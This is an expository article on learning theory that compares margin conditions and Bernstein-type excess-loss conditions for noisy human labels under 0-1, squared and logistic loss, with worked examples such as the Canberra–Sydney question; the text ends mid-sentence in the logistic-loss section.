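# Margin conditions on noisy human answers under 0-1, squared and logistic loss

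## Noisy answers, three losses and two conditions

Much of machine learning starts from people's answers to questions such as which label fits a photograph, whether a comment is abusive, or which of two replies is better. People disagree, so one recorded answer is only a noisy sign of what most people would answer. Statistical learning theory, which studies how many examples a learner needs to predict well, has two standard assumptions that limit this noise. Under a margin condition, one answer is more likely than the other by at least a fixed gap on every question. Under an excess-loss condition, the average squared difference in loss between any model and the best model is at most a constant times the average difference. When such a condition holds, a learner's error can fall like 1/n, where n is the number of answers, rather than the 1/√n that is guaranteed in general.

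### One question and its gap

Suppose people are asked whether the capital of Australia is Canberra or Sydney, and 75% get it right. Let x be the question and Y the answer of a randomly chosen person, coded as 1 for Canberra and 0 for Sydney. The probability of answer 1 is η(x) = P(Y = 1 | x) = 0.75. The signed gap m(x) = 2η(x) − 1 is the share of people who answer 1 minus the share who answer 0, which here is 0.75 − 0.25 = 0.5. Its sign shows which answer is more common, and its size |m(x)| shows by how much, from 0 for an even split to 1 when everyone agrees. Swapping the codes 0 and 1 changes m(x) to −0.5 but leaves |m(x)| unchanged.

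The majority answer is the one people give more often, and the correct answer is the true one. In the example, the two are the same. Until the section "When most people give the wrong answer", we assume that people are noisy but not systematically mistaken, so we use the two terms interchangeably.

The learner receives n pairs, each containing a question drawn from some distribution and one random person's answer to it. It does not have access to η(x). From these pairs it picks a model, a rule that turns questions into predictions. The model's quality is its average loss on new pairs.

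### What each loss rewards

Under 0-1 loss, the loss is 1 if the model predicts a different answer from the one the person gave, and 0 otherwise. Predicting answer 1 has an expected loss of 1 − η and predicting answer 0 has an expected loss of η, so the best prediction is the majority answer. The rule that always predicts the majority answer is called the Bayes classifier. Even this rule has an expected loss of min(η, 1 − η), which is 0.25 for the Canberra question because a quarter of people give the other answer.

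Squared loss applies to a model that outputs a number p between 0 and 1 and pays (Y − p)². The average splits into two parts,

E(Y − p)² = η(1 − η) + (p − η)²,

and only the second depends on p. The best prediction is therefore p = η = 0.75, with 0.1875 left over that no model can remove. If the model may output only 0 or 1, squared loss turns into 0-1 loss and the best prediction jumps from 0.75 to 1.

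For logistic loss, the model outputs a score s, which can be any real number, and σ(s) = 1/(1 + e^(−s)) is the probability it assigns to answer 1. The loss is −ln σ(s) if the person answers 1 and −ln(1 − σ(s)) if the person answers 0. The derivative of the average loss with respect to s is σ(s) − η, which is zero when σ(s) = η, so the best score is the log-odds ln(η/(1 − η)). For the Canberra question, the best score is ln 3 ≈ 1.10, and the average loss at that score is about 0.56. On a unanimous question the log-odds are infinite and no finite score is best, which is one reason results for logistic loss usually cap the scores.

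These are the standard targets. *Fast Rates in Statistical and Online Learning* (Van Erven, Grünwald and colleagues, 2015) lists the Bayes classifier for classification, the conditional mean of Y for squared loss and the true probabilities for logarithmic loss, of which logistic loss is the two-answer case. All three targets identify the same majority answer, since η > 1/2, m > 0 and positive log-odds are equivalent. A model must recover the exact 75 to 25 split of opinion to minimize squared or logistic loss, but it only has to predict the majority answer to minimize 0-1 loss.

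### The margin condition

The margin condition with gap h is

|m(x)| ≥ h for every question x.

Massart and Nédélec (2006), in *Risk Bounds for Statistical Learning*, write the margin condition as |2η(x) − 1| ≥ h, where η(x) is the probability that the answer to question x is 1. The condition excludes nothing when h = 0 and requires everyone to agree on every question when h = 1. Questions that all split 75 to 25 satisfy it with h = 0.5.

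The gap matters because it is the price of a mistake. A model that says "Sydney" has an average 0-1 loss of 0.75 where the best model has 0.25, and the difference of 0.5 is exactly |m(x)|. Over all questions, the average 0-1 loss of a model f exceeds that of the Bayes classifier by

E[ |m(X)| · 1{f(X) ≠ majority answer} ],

where 1{…} equals 1 if the event in braces happens and 0 otherwise. On a question that splits 50.5 to 49.5, the wrong choice costs only 0.01, and a learner needs a great many answers to notice so small a difference. The margin condition removes such questions.

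A low average error rate does not guarantee that the condition holds for any positive h. Suppose people are unanimous on 90% of questions and split evenly on the other 10%. The Bayes classifier then errs on only 5% of answers, far below the 25% of the running example, but the largest h that satisfies the condition is 0.

Authors write the condition in different units. *User-friendly introduction to PAC-Bayes bounds* (Alquier, 2021) uses |η − 1/2| ≥ τ, and Yan's lecture notes, *Fast rate under margin condition*, use γ instead of τ. Because |η − 1/2| is half of |m|, τ and γ both equal h/2, so a margin of 0.25 in these units corresponds to the 0.5 in the Canberra question. Other texts give the error rate of the majority answer instead.

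| Quantity | In terms of h | 60–40 split | 75–25 split | 90–10 split | Unanimous |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gap (Massart and Nédélec's h) | h | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 1 |
| Half-gap (Alquier's τ, Yan's γ) | h/2 | 0.1 | 0.25 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| Share giving the majority answer | (1 + h)/2 | 0.6 | 0.75 | 0.9 | 1 |
| Error rate of the majority answer | (1 − h)/2 | 0.4 | 0.25 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Size of the log-odds | ln((1 + h)/(1 − h)) | 0.41 | 1.10 | 2.20 | infinite |

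The columns are exact for a question whose gap is exactly h. For a set of questions, the condition gives only one-sided bounds. The error rate of the Bayes classifier is at most (1 − h)/2, and every log-odds is at least as large as the value in the last row.

A fixed gap on every question is a strong assumption, and a softer version allows close questions provided they are rare. This graded margin condition, in the form that Tsybakov (2004), in *Optimal Aggregation of Classifiers in Statistical Learning*, uses, is

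P( |η(X) − 1/2| ≤ t ) ≤ C·t^α for all small t > 0.

A larger α means fewer close questions, and the fixed gap is the limit as α goes to infinity. Texts define α differently, so it is not safe to copy from one to another. Yan first writes the exponent as α/(1 − α). Yan's α therefore lies between 0 and 1 and equals α/(1 + α) in Tsybakov's notation.

### The excess-loss condition

The second condition concerns a model and a loss together. Let f* be the model with the lowest average loss in the class of models under consideration. On a single question and answer, the excess loss of another model f is

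Z = loss of f − loss of f*.

The excess-loss condition with constant B is

E[Z²] ≤ B · E[Z] for every model f in the class.

*Empirical minimization* (Bartlett and Mendelson, 2006) defines the Bernstein condition more generally as E[Z²] ≤ B·(E[Z])^β with 0 < β ≤ 1, and calls a class that satisfies it a Bernstein class. The version with β = 1 is the strongest, and Alquier writes K for its constant. The constant depends on the scale of the loss. For example, Van Erven and colleagues put a factor of 1/2 in front of the squared loss, which halves B.

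If 0 ≤ Z ≤ b, then Z² ≤ bZ, so the condition holds with B = b. This makes noise-free data easy, because if f* never errs, the excess loss is just the loss of f, which cannot be negative. With noisy answers, the excess loss can be negative. For example, a model that answers "Sydney" has a higher loss than f* on three people in four and a lower loss on the fourth, who also said Sydney. Positive and negative values partly cancel in E[Z] but not in E[Z²], so the mean can be tiny while the mean square stays large.

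The two conditions also use different reference predictors. The margin condition depends only on how people answer, and it controls the excess loss over the Bayes classifier, whether or not any model in the class can reproduce that classifier. The excess-loss condition compares f with the best model in the class. Van Erven and colleagues note that the Bernstein condition generalises Tsybakov's to other losses and to classes that lack the ideal predictor. For 0-1 loss and a class that contains the Bayes classifier, a gap of h gives B = 1/h. For squared and logistic loss, with bounded predictions and a suitable class, the condition holds for some B even without a gap.

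### Why a variance bound speeds up learning

Consider a learner that picks the model with the lowest average loss on n answers, and a bad model f whose true mean excess loss is r > 0. The learner can prefer f to f* only if the n observed excess losses average zero or less, that is, if their average falls at least r below its true value. Bernstein's inequality, a classical bound on how far an average strays from its mean, limits the chance of this. If |Z| ≤ b and E[Z²] = v, the chance is at most

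2·exp( −n·r² / (2(v + br/3)) ).

Suppose first that nothing is known about v except that it is at most b². For small r the exponent is then about −n·r²/(2b²), and the bound becomes small only once r is well above b/√n. Now add the excess-loss condition, v ≤ B·r. One factor of r cancels, and the bound becomes

2·exp( −n·r / (2(B + b/3)) ),

which drops below a chosen level δ as soon as r ≥ 2(B + b/3)·ln(2/δ)/n. With b = 1, δ = 0.05 and B = 2, the value for 0-1 loss in the running example, this threshold is 0.017 for 1,000 answers and 0.0017 for 10,000. Without the condition the thresholds are 0.087 and 0.027. Ten times the data makes the first guarantee ten times sharper and the second only about three times.

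The cancellation depends on using the variance. Alquier's introductory bound uses Hoeffding's inequality, which depends only on the range of the losses, so for a loss between 0 and 1 it has the form √(ln(1/δ)/(2n)) however good the model is. If a learner chooses among M models instead of two, as in Yan's notes, the argument must hold for all of them at once, which replaces ln(2/δ) with ln(2M/δ) and leaves the 1/n factor unchanged.

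For infinite classes, a measure of richness such as the VC dimension V replaces the logarithm of M. V is the largest number of questions on which the class can produce every possible pattern of answers. Massart and Nédélec prove that, if the class contains the Bayes classifier, the learner's expected excess 0-1 loss is at most of order √(V/n) with no gap, and of order V/(nh), up to a logarithmic factor, once the gap h exceeds √(V/n). They also prove that no method can improve on the smaller of these two rates in the worst case, apart from constants. With V = 10 and n = 1,000, the threshold √(V/n) is 0.1, so a guaranteed gap of 0.5 would improve the order of the bound but a gap of 0.05 would not.

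The same paper uses the 75–25 split to show why the gap is a better guide than the overall error rate. An earlier bound by Luc Devroye and Gábor Lugosi is of order √(LV/n), where L is the error rate of the Bayes classifier, so it approaches 1/n only when L is close to zero. With h = 1/2 on every question, L is 1/4 however large n is, but the gap-based bound is still of the order of the square of the earlier one.

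Intermediate conditions give rates between n^(−1/2) and n^(−1). If v ≤ B·r^β, the exponent in Bernstein's inequality is of order n·r^(2−β), so the threshold for r shrinks like n^(−1/(2−β)). For 0-1 loss and a class that contains the Bayes classifier, Tsybakov's exponent α corresponds to β = α/(1 + α). When the share of questions within t of an even split is proportional to t, α is 1, β is 1/2 and the rate is n^(−2/3).

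### Where the conditions come from

The graded condition is the oldest. Mammen and Tsybakov (1999), in *Smooth Discrimination Analysis*, studied a slightly different problem: deciding which of two populations a new observation belongs to, given samples from both. They assumed that the region where the populations' densities f and g differ by less than t has size at most a constant times t^α. Under this assumption, they found that the error of the best rules can fall faster than 1/√n, the usual rate for problems with finitely many unknowns. Tsybakov applied the idea to questions with noisy answers and constructed a classifier that reaches the fast rate, up to a logarithmic factor, and does not require knowing the exponent. Massart and Nédélec focused on the fixed gap because it is easier to interpret, and treated h as a free parameter that may shrink as n grows. The fixed-gap condition is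 called "Massart's condition" because of this work. Bartlett and Mendelson stated the excess-loss condition for general losses and named it after Bernstein's inequality, which can be used to advantage when the condition holds.

"Margin" has a second meaning in machine learning. A model's score margin is the difference between the scores it gives two answers. For example, if a model scores "Canberra" at 2.0 and "Sydney" at 0.5, its score margin is 1.5. Tsybakov separates his assumption from such "data-dependent notions of margin", since his is a condition on the joint distribution of questions and answers, which training a model does not change. A model may have a large score margin on a question that splits people evenly, and a poorly trained model may have a small one on a question where everyone agrees. Only at the optimum of logistic loss does the difference in scores equal the log-odds,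 which are 1.10 for a gap of 0.5. Away from that optimum, a large score margin is not evidence of a large gap.

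## 0-1 loss: the constant is one over the gap

Under 0-1 loss, the margin condition and the excess-loss condition are nearly the same. The previous section gave B = 1/h when the gap is h and the class contains the Bayes classifier. Conversely, if a constant B works for every possible model, the gap is at least 1/B.

### From the gap to the constant

Let f* be the Bayes classifier, which always predicts the majority answer, and let f be any other model. The excess loss of f on one question and one person's answer is

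Z = 1{f(X) ≠ Y} − 1{f*(X) ≠ Y}.

Where f and f* agree, Z = 0. Where they differ, exactly one of them matches the person's answer, because there are only two answers. Then Z = 1 if the person gave the majority answer and Z = −1 if not.

On a question where f and f* differ, the mean of Z is the share of people who give the majority answer minus the share who give the other one, which is |m(x)|. Averaging over questions gives the formula from the previous section:

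E[Z] = E[ |m(X)| · 1{f(X) ≠ f*(X)} ].

Since 1 and −1 both square to 1, Z² equals 1 wherever f and f* differ, whatever the person answered. Therefore

E[Z²] = P( f(X) ≠ f*(X) ).

Now suppose that |m(x)| ≥ h on every question. Putting h in place of |m(X)| can only lower the first average, so

E[Z] ≥ h · P( f(X) ≠ f*(X) ) = h · E[Z²],

and dividing by h gives E[Z²] ≤ (1/h)·E[Z]. If every question has a gap of exactly h, this is an equality, so no smaller constant works in general.

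*A general condition for fast rates in multi-group learning* (Sun, Chzhen and colleagues, 2026) proves the same result from the same two identities. It writes the constant as 1/(2β), where β is the half-gap, as in *Fundamental Novel Consistency Theory* (2025). *Is Multi-Distribution Learning as Easy as PAC Learning* (2026) instead starts from the noise rate, (1 − h)/2.

To see what the constant measures, suppose all questions have the same gap and a model gives the minority answer on one in ten.

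| Split of answers | Gap h | B = 1/h | Mean excess loss | Mean squared excess loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95–5 | 0.9 | 1.11 | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| 75–25 | 0.5 | 2 | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| 55–45 | 0.1 | 10 | 0.01 | 0.10 |
| 50–50 | 0 | none | 0 | 0.10 |

The last column does not change, because it depends only on how often the model's answer differs from the majority's. The mean excess loss, which the learner has to detect, shrinks in proportion to the gap. A small gap may therefore bring little benefit at first. With 1,000 answers, the 5% threshold from the previous section is 0.011 for h = 0.9 but 0.076 for h = 0.1, close to the 0.087 that holds with no condition.

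At h = 0 the condition fails. A model that differs from f* only on evenly split questions has zero mean excess loss but positive mean squared excess loss, so no finite B works. The condition also fails without exact ties if, for every t > 0, some questions have gaps below t. A model that differs from f* only on those questions requires B to be at least 1/t, and t can be arbitrarily small.

The requirement that the class contain f* also matters. Suppose two questions are asked equally often and people are unanimous on both, so h = 1. Suppose the class contains only two models, one right only on the first question and the other right only on the second. Both have an average loss of 1/2, so the excess loss of one over the other has mean 0. But its square is always 1, so again no B exists, even though the answers contain no noise.

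### From the constant back to the gap

Suppose the excess-loss condition holds with constant B for every possible classifier. Let A be the set of questions with |m(x)| < 1/B, and let f give the minority answer on A and the majority answer everywhere else. Since f differs from f* exactly on A, the condition becomes

P(A) ≤ B · E[ |m(X)| · 1{X ∈ A} ], or equivalently E[ (1 − B·|m(X)|) · 1{X ∈ A} ] ≤ 0.

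The quantity 1 − B·|m(X)| is strictly positive on A, so its average over A can be zero or less only if A has probability zero. Hence |m(x)| ≥ 1/B for all questions x outside a set of probability zero.

Pentacaput (2018), in *Optimal exponential bounds on the accuracy of classification*, gives a more general equivalence, in which a margin condition holds if and only if

E[ |m(X)| · 1{X ∈ G} ] ≥ c · P(G)^κ for every set of questions G.

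The fixed gap is the case κ = 1, with c = h. Pentacaput's margin condition counts only questions with 0 < |η − 1/2| ≤ t, so it ignores exact ties. But the equivalence requires ties to have probability zero, because if G consists of tied questions, the left side is 0 whatever the value of c.

The converse relies on a classifier that errs on the close questions and nowhere else. A restricted class may contain no such classifier, and then it can satisfy the excess-loss condition with a much weaker margin. Dividing the two identities gives

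E[Z] / E[Z²] = the average gap over the questions on which f departs from the majority.

If a class contains f*, its best constant is therefore one over the smallest such average among its models. The excess-loss condition restricts only these averages, while the margin condition restricts the gap on each question.

For example, let x be spread evenly between 0 and 1, and let m(x) = x. People split almost evenly near x = 0 and agree almost completely near x = 1. The majority answer is 1 throughout, but the gap has no positive lower bound. Suppose first that the models answer 1 up to some cutoff s and 0 above it. Such a model errs between s and 1, where the average gap is (1 + s)/2, which is at least 1/2, so B = 2 works. Suppose instead that the models answer 0 below s and 1 above it. The average gap where they err is then s/2, which goes to zero with s, so no B works. Both classes contain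 f*, and people's answers are the same in both cases.

### More than two answers

With K possible answers, let p₁(x) and p₂(x) be the probabilities of the most common and second most common answers. The gap is p₁(x) − p₂(x), which equals |m(x)| when K = 2. Here f* predicts the most common answer, even if fewer than half of people give it.

Suppose that f predicts answer j to a question whose most common answer is k. Then Z = 1 if the person answers k and Z = −1 if the person answers j. If the person gives some third answer, both rules are wrong and Z = 0. The mean of Z is the probability of k minus the probability of j, an identity that Mohri and Zhong (2025), in *Beyond Tsybakov*, use as their starting point. Since j is at most as common as the runner-up, this mean is at least the gap. The mean of Z² is the sum of the two probabilities, which is at most 1. Together these give

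E[Z²] ≤ P( f(X) ≠ f*(X) ) ≤ (1/h) · E[Z],

so B = 1/h still suffices.

With more than two answers, one over the gap is not always the best constant, because third answers lower the mean square. Suppose 50% of people say Canberra, 30% Sydney and 20% Melbourne. The gap is 0.2, so the general result gives B = 5. A model that answers "Sydney" has a mean excess loss of 0.2 and a mean square of 0.8, a ratio of 4. A model that answers "Melbourne" has a mean excess loss of 0.3 and a mean square of 0.7, a ratio of about 2.3. If every question had this split, B = 4 would be enough. Over all classifiers, the best constant is the largest value of (p₁ + p₂)/(p₁ − p₂) on any question. The converse is also weaker. If a constant B holds for every classifier, the gap is at least (p₁ + p₂)/B, which may be as low as 2/(KB).

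*A Multiclass Classification Approach to Label Ranking* (Clémençon and Vogel, 2020) uses a different condition, which applies to every pair of answers because the goal is to sort them all from most to least common. Among people who choose either answer in a pair, the share choosing one of them must differ from 1/2 by at least H. The Canberra split above satisfies this with H = 0.1. A 40–30–30 split fails for every positive H because the last two answers tie, although the top answer still leads by 0.1. A gap between the first two answers is enough if the goal is only to learn the most common one.

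### When close questions are rare

In terms of the signed gap, the graded margin condition from the previous section is

P( |m(X)| ≤ t ) ≤ C·t^a for every t > 0.

Here a is Tsybakov's exponent α. C is 2^(−a) times the constant in the condition on |η − 1/2|, because the condition here is on |m|. If the condition holds only for small t, a larger C makes it hold for all t.

Write p for the share of questions on which f departs from the majority and r for its mean excess loss. With a fixed gap, p ≤ r/h. To find the substitute, note that the mean of a non-negative quantity is the area under the curve of its tail probabilities. At most a share C·t^a of questions have gaps of t or less, so at least p − C·t^a of the questions are ones on which f errs and the gap exceeds t. For any u > 0,

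r ≥ ∫₀^u (p − C·t^a) dt = u·p − C·u^(1+a)/(1+a).

The right side is largest at u = (p/C)^(1/a), where it equals (a/(1+a))·C^(−1/a)·p^((1+a)/a). Solving for p gives

P( f(X) ≠ f*(X) ) ≤ C′·r^(a/(1+a)), with C′ = ((1+a)/a)^(a/(1+a)) · C^(1/(1+a)).

This argument is from Mohri and Zhong, who write α for a/(1+a). The constant cannot be improved in general. In the example with m(x) = x, both a and C are 1, so the bound becomes p ≤ √(2r). A model that disagrees with the majority on exactly the questions below s has p = s and r = s²/2, so the two sides are equal. The bound is much weaker than the one for a fixed gap. With an excess loss of 0.01, f can disagree with the majority on up to 14% of questions in this example, but on at most 2% if h = 0.5.

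Pentacaput's equivalence also covers this case, with κ = (1 + a)/a. The graded condition can be recovered from a bound p ≤ C′·r^(a/(1+a)) that holds for every classifier. The classifier that errs exactly where |m(x)| ≤ t has excess loss at most t·p, and substituting this into the bound gives p ≤ C′^(1+a)·t^a. The recovered condition has the same exponent as the original, and its constant is larger by a factor of at most e ≈ 2.72.

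Because p is also the mean square of Z, the bound is Bartlett and Mendelson's general excess-loss condition with exponent β = a/(1+a). With this β, the rate n^(−1/(2−β)) becomes n^(−(1+a)/(2+a)).

| a | β = a/(1+a) | Rate | Rate at n = 10,000, ignoring constants |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no restriction) | 0 | n^(−1/2) | 0.0100 |
| 1 | 1/2 | n^(−2/3) | 0.0022 |
| 2 | 2/3 | n^(−3/4) | 0.0010 |
| 4 | 4/5 | n^(−5/6) | 0.0005 |
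| infinite (fixed gap) | 1 | n^(−1) | 0.0001 |

Yan and *Enhanced H-Consistency Bounds* (2024) both use α for the number in the second column. Van Erven and colleagues call it β. In one worked example they give β = 0 for the fixed gap, but their own definition gives β = 1.

These rates apply to finite classes that contain f* and, up to logarithmic factors, to classes of finite VC dimension that contain f*. Rates are slower for richer classes. Pentacaput considers questions described by d numbers and assumes that η varies smoothly with them, with smoothness index b. The best possible rate is then n^(−(1+a)/(2+a+d/b)). With a = 1, d = 10 and b = 2, this is n^(−1/4), which is slower than 1/√n even under the graded condition. Without that condition, the rate would be closer to n^(−1/7). For λ above this critical level, the chance that the excess loss exceeds λ falls like exp(−c·n·λ^((2+a)/(1+a)))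 for some constant c. The power of λ ranges from 2 with no restriction to 1 with a fixed gap, as in the Bernstein calculation of the previous section.

### Gaps within groups of questions

A few divisive topics are enough to violate the gap condition, even if it holds everywhere else. Sun and colleagues therefore assume the gap for one group of questions at a time. They study multi-group learning, where a single predictor must do well on each of many overlapping groups, such as medical questions and questions from teenagers.

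Their condition on a group g requires that the half-gap be at least β_g on every question in g and that the class contain a model that gives the majority answer throughout g. This model may differ between groups. The excess-loss condition then holds on g with constant 1/(2β_g), one over the group's own gap. If the class has M models and there are G groups, the predictor's excess loss on g is of order ln(MG)/(n·P(g)), apart from the constant and smaller logarithmic terms, where n·P(g) is the expected number of answers to questions in g. The same predictor keeps the usual square-root rate on groups without a gap, and using it does not require knowing which groups have one.

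The predictor treats each pair of a model and a group as an expert that makes predictions only on questions in that group. It goes through the answers one by one, shifting weight towards experts with low losses, then averages the weights over all rounds. A simpler method would split the questions into regions whose questions all belong to the same groups and fit a model to each region. Sun and colleagues construct cases in which this simpler method does worse by a factor of order √G.

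The predictor mixes models, so the excess-loss condition must hold for weighted mixtures as well as for single models. A gap on every question ensures this, because the two identities apply to each model in the mixture and the square of an average is at most the average of the squares. Sun and colleagues construct a family of problems in which every single model satisfies the condition on every group with constant 6, and the best model on each group beats the others by a fixed amount on average. These weaker assumptions do not suffice, because for any learner, some problem in the family produces an excess loss of at least 1/(14·√(n·P(g))) on some group with probability at least 0.28. They also prove a graded version for groups, with n·P(g) in place of n and the same exponents as in the table above.

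### Gaps where a model errs

Mohri and Zhong weaken the graded condition in another direction. A close question does no harm if every model in the class answers it as the majority does. They define the model margin of f on x as the probability of the most common answer minus the probability of the answer f predicts. For two answers it is |m(x)| where f departs from the majority and 0 elsewhere. Despite its name, it involves people's answer probabilities, so it is not the score margin. Their condition, in the notation used here, is

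P( 0 < model margin of f ≤ t ) ≤ C·t^a for every f in the class and every t > 0.

The graded condition implies this weaker one, because the model margin is at least the gap wherever f errs. The derivation above needs only the weaker condition, so the exponent and C′ stay the same. Mohri and Zhong show that the weaker condition can hold when the graded one fails. In their example, the gaps shrink too fast near x = 0 for the graded condition to hold with a chosen exponent, but the class contains only f*, so no model errs and the weaker condition holds trivially.

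That example proves the logical point but gives the learner nothing to learn. The earlier class with cutoffs is more informative. When m(x) = x and the models answer 0 above s, a model with a cutoff near zero errs on almost all close questions, so the model-margin condition holds only with a = 1, which gives the rate n^(−2/3). But the average gap where such a model errs is at least 1/2, so the excess-loss condition holds with B = 2 and gives 1/n. The model-margin condition is therefore sufficient but can understate the rate, because it still counts the smallest gaps instead of averaging them. This fits with how *PAC-Bayes, MAC-Bayes and Conditional Mutual Information* (Grünwald, Steinke and Zakynthinou, 2021) orders the older conditions, with Massart's the strongest, Tsybakov's weaker and Bernstein's weaker still.

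### The central condition

Van Erven and colleagues relate all of these to what they call the central condition: for some θ > 0, every model f in the class satisfies E[e^(−θZ)] ≤ 1. The exponential gives heavy weight to cases where f beats f*, so the condition limits how often and by how much that happens. For a two-answer question with gap h on which f errs, it becomes

((1 + h)/2)·e^(−θ) + ((1 − h)/2)·e^θ ≤ 1,

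which holds for θ between 0 and ln((1 + h)/(1 − h)). The largest θ is therefore the size of the log-odds: 2.94 for h = 0.9, 1.10 for h = 0.5 and 0.20 for h = 0.1. At h = 0 no positive θ works. For small gaps θ is close to 2h, or 2/B, and Van Erven and colleagues prove that this inverse relation holds for bounded losses in general. The excess-loss condition with constant B implies the central condition with θ proportional to 1/B, and the reverse implication holds with a different factor. If θ may shrink as the permitted error shrinks, the equivalence extends to the intermediate exponents. For unbounded losses it breaks down, because a very large loss for f makes E[Z²] large but only makes e^(−θZ) smaller. Logarithmic loss can therefore satisfy the central condition where the excess-loss condition fails.

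## Squared and logistic loss: a constant without a gap

Under 0-1 loss the constant is 1/h, so a single group of evenly split questions can leave no finite constant. Models that output probabilities avoid this problem. Suppose people split 50–50 and a model predicts 0.51. Its mean excess squared loss and its mean squared excess are both 0.0001 to four decimal places. The two shrink together as the prediction approaches 0.50, so their ratio stays bounded and the excess-loss condition can hold without a gap. The condition does require a loss that curves around its minimum and a model class that is either convex or well-specified, meaning that it contains the true probabilities η.

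### Squared loss

Code the answers as 0 and 1 and let the models predict numbers between 0 and 1. The excess loss of f over the best model f* is a difference of two squares, so it factors:

Z = (Y − f)² − (Y − f*)² = (f − f*)(f + f* − 2Y).

The second factor lies between −2 and 2, so Z² ≤ 4(f − f*)². We still need to show that the mean of (f − f*)² is at most E[Z].

This step uses convexity. A class is convex if it contains every weighted average of any two of its models. Move a small fraction t of the way from f* to f. The resulting model is in the class, so its average loss cannot be below that of f*. The change in loss is

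2t·E[(f − f*)(f* − Y)] + t²·E(f − f*)².

For very small t the first term dominates, so it cannot be negative. At t = 1 the whole expression equals E[Z], and dropping the first term leaves E[Z] ≥ E(f − f*)². Therefore

E[Z²] ≤ 4·E(f − f*)² ≤ 4·E[Z].

So B = 4 for every convex class, however people answer and however badly the class fits them.

No constant smaller than 4 works for all convex classes. Suppose everyone gives answer 1 to two questions that are asked equally often, but every model in the class has two predictions that add up to 0.1. The best model predicts 0.05 on both. A model that predicts 0.05 + t on one and 0.05 − t on the other has a mean excess loss of t² and a mean squared excess of 3.61t² + t⁴. The ratio of the mean squared excess to the mean excess is therefore at least 3.61, and it approaches 4 as the required sum approaches zero.

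The constant improves if the class is well specified, because f* is then η itself. On a question x, the excess loss has mean (f − η)² and mean square

(f − η)² · [ (f − η)² + 4η(1 − η) ].

The bracket is largest when two thirds of people give one answer and the model assigns that answer probability zero. It then equals 4/9 + 8/9, so B = 4/3. The derivation does not use convexity. When the model's probability is close to η, the bracket is about 4η(1 − η), or 1 − m² in terms of the signed gap. This is 1 on an evenly split question and 0.75 on the Canberra question, so the bracket is only slightly larger on close questions.

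Mitchell and van de Geer (2008), in *Optimal oracle inequalities for model selection*, give the well-specified constant as 4σ² + K², where σ² bounds the variance of the answers and K bounds the error of the predictions. With answers of 0 and 1, σ² is at most 1/4 and K is at most 1, so their constant is 2. It exceeds 4/3 because it adds the largest possible noise to the largest possible error, although the first occurs only when answers are evenly split and the second only when they are unanimous. Wang and Yang (2026), in *PAC-Bayes Bounds for Gibbs Posteriors via Singular Learning Theory*, give a much larger constant, 33 in this setting, which controls the exponential moments of the excess loss as well as its variance.

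Some texts code the answers as −1 and 1, so the best prediction is m(x) instead of η(x). All differences double, so squared losses quadruple. B also quadruples, to 16 for a convex class and 16/3 for a well-specified one. This makes learning neither easier nor harder, because the excess loss is also four times as large.

### What happens without convexity or curvature

If the models may predict only 0 or 1, squared loss equals 0-1 loss, so the constant is again 1/h. The argument above doesn't apply because the class contains no averages of different models to compare with f*.

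Less extreme predictions do not help by themselves. Suppose a class has two models, one that always predicts 0.25 and one that always predicts 0.75. If every question has the same η slightly above 1/2, the worse model's excess loss is 1/2 or −1/2, depending on the answer. Its mean is m/2 and its mean square is 1/4, so B = 1/(2h). If the class also contains all predictions between 0.25 and 0.75, it contains η, and B is at most 4/3 even when people split evenly.

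Kanade, Rebeschini and Vaškevičius (2024) discuss this failure for finite classes in general in *Exponential Tail Local Rademacher Complexity Risk Bounds Without the Bernstein Condition*. They note that every proper learner, meaning one that must return a model from the class, is suboptimal for this problem, even with two models. Adding all averages of the models to the class restores the constant but makes the class richer. They cite a result by Guillaume Lecué and Shahar Mendelson that picking the lowest-loss average can leave an excess loss of order 1/√n. Jean-Yves Audibert's star algorithm adds fewer averages. It first finds the model with the lowest loss on the data, then searches only the line segments that join this model to the others. Kanade and colleagues prove fast rates for such learners by replacing the excess-loss condition with a condition on the learner's output.

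If the loss has no curvature, the constant depends on the gap even when the class is convex. The hinge loss, which support vector machines use, is max(0, 1 − ys) for an answer y of −1 or 1 and a score s. It is linear in s for scores between −1 and 1. The majority answer is the score with the lowest expected loss, and the mean excess loss on a question is |m|·|f − f*|. Since |f − f*| is at most 2, the mean square of the excess loss is at most 2/|m| times its mean, so the constant is 2/h. *Estimation bounds and sharp oracle inequalities of regularized procedures* (Alquier, Cottet and Lecué, 2017) explains this dependence, and proves fast rates for logistic loss from curvature and for hinge loss from the margin condition.

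Their simulations suggest that the choice of class can matter more than the gap. They filled in 200-by-200 tables of two-valued answers from 20% of the entries, after reversing each observed answer with probability 0.1, so every entry had a gap of 0.8. In one design, the table of majority answers had rank 5, meaning that its rows were combinations of five patterns. The error rate on majority answers was 0.8% with hinge loss and 3.1% with logistic loss. In another design, the underlying scores had rank 5 but their signs generally did not, and the error rates were 19.3% with hinge loss and 18.3% with logistic loss. They ran each simulation once, so only the difference between the designs is large enough to rely on.

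### Logistic loss: the curvature constant

For a score s, the logistic loss is ln(1 + e^s) − Y·s. Its second derivative,

σ(s)(1 − σ(s)) = 1/(2 + e^s + e^(−s)),

is 1/4 at s = 0 and falls towards zero as the score grows in either direction. If all scores lie between −b and b, it is never below 1/(2 + e^b + e^(−b)).

Let f and f* now stand for the scores the two models give. In a convex class, the average loss cannot fall as one starts to move from f* towards f. Beyond that, the loss rises above its tangent by at least half the smallest curvature times the squared distance. Hence

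E(f − f*)² ≤ A·E[Z], with A = 2(2 + e^b + e^(−b)).

The curvature constant A bounds the distance between scores, whereas B bounds the variation in losses. Chinot, Lecué and Lerasle (2019), in *Robust Statistical learning with Lipschitz and convex loss functions*, distinguish the two and point out that the bound on scores is stronger. Changing a score by some amount changes the logistic loss by at most that amount, so Z² ≤ (f − f*)². Any valid A is therefore also a valid B, but the converse does not follow.

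A finite A requires some limit on the scores. The mean excess loss is at most the root-mean-square distance between a model's scores and those of f*, so the bound can hold for every model only if that distance never exceeds A. Linear models with unlimited weights can exceed this limit, so Chinot and colleagues require the bound only for models at one particular distance from f*.

Alquier and colleagues state the constant as 4e^(2b). This is valid but much larger than necessary, since 2(2 + e^b + e^(−b)) holds under the same assumptions and grows like e^b. The smaller constant is the best possible in general, because when the log-odds equal b on every question, the ratio approaches this constant as the model's scores approach b from below.

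The exponential growth comes from questions with extreme scores, and it disappears if such questions are rare enough. For models that are linear in normally distributed features, with a weight vector of length at most R ≥ 1, Alquier and colleagues prove a curvature constant of order R³. Their result does not require a well-specified class.

### Logistic loss: the variance constant

If the class is well specified, a different argument gives a far smaller B. Let p*(y) be the true probability of answer y and p_f(y) the probability the model gives it. Then

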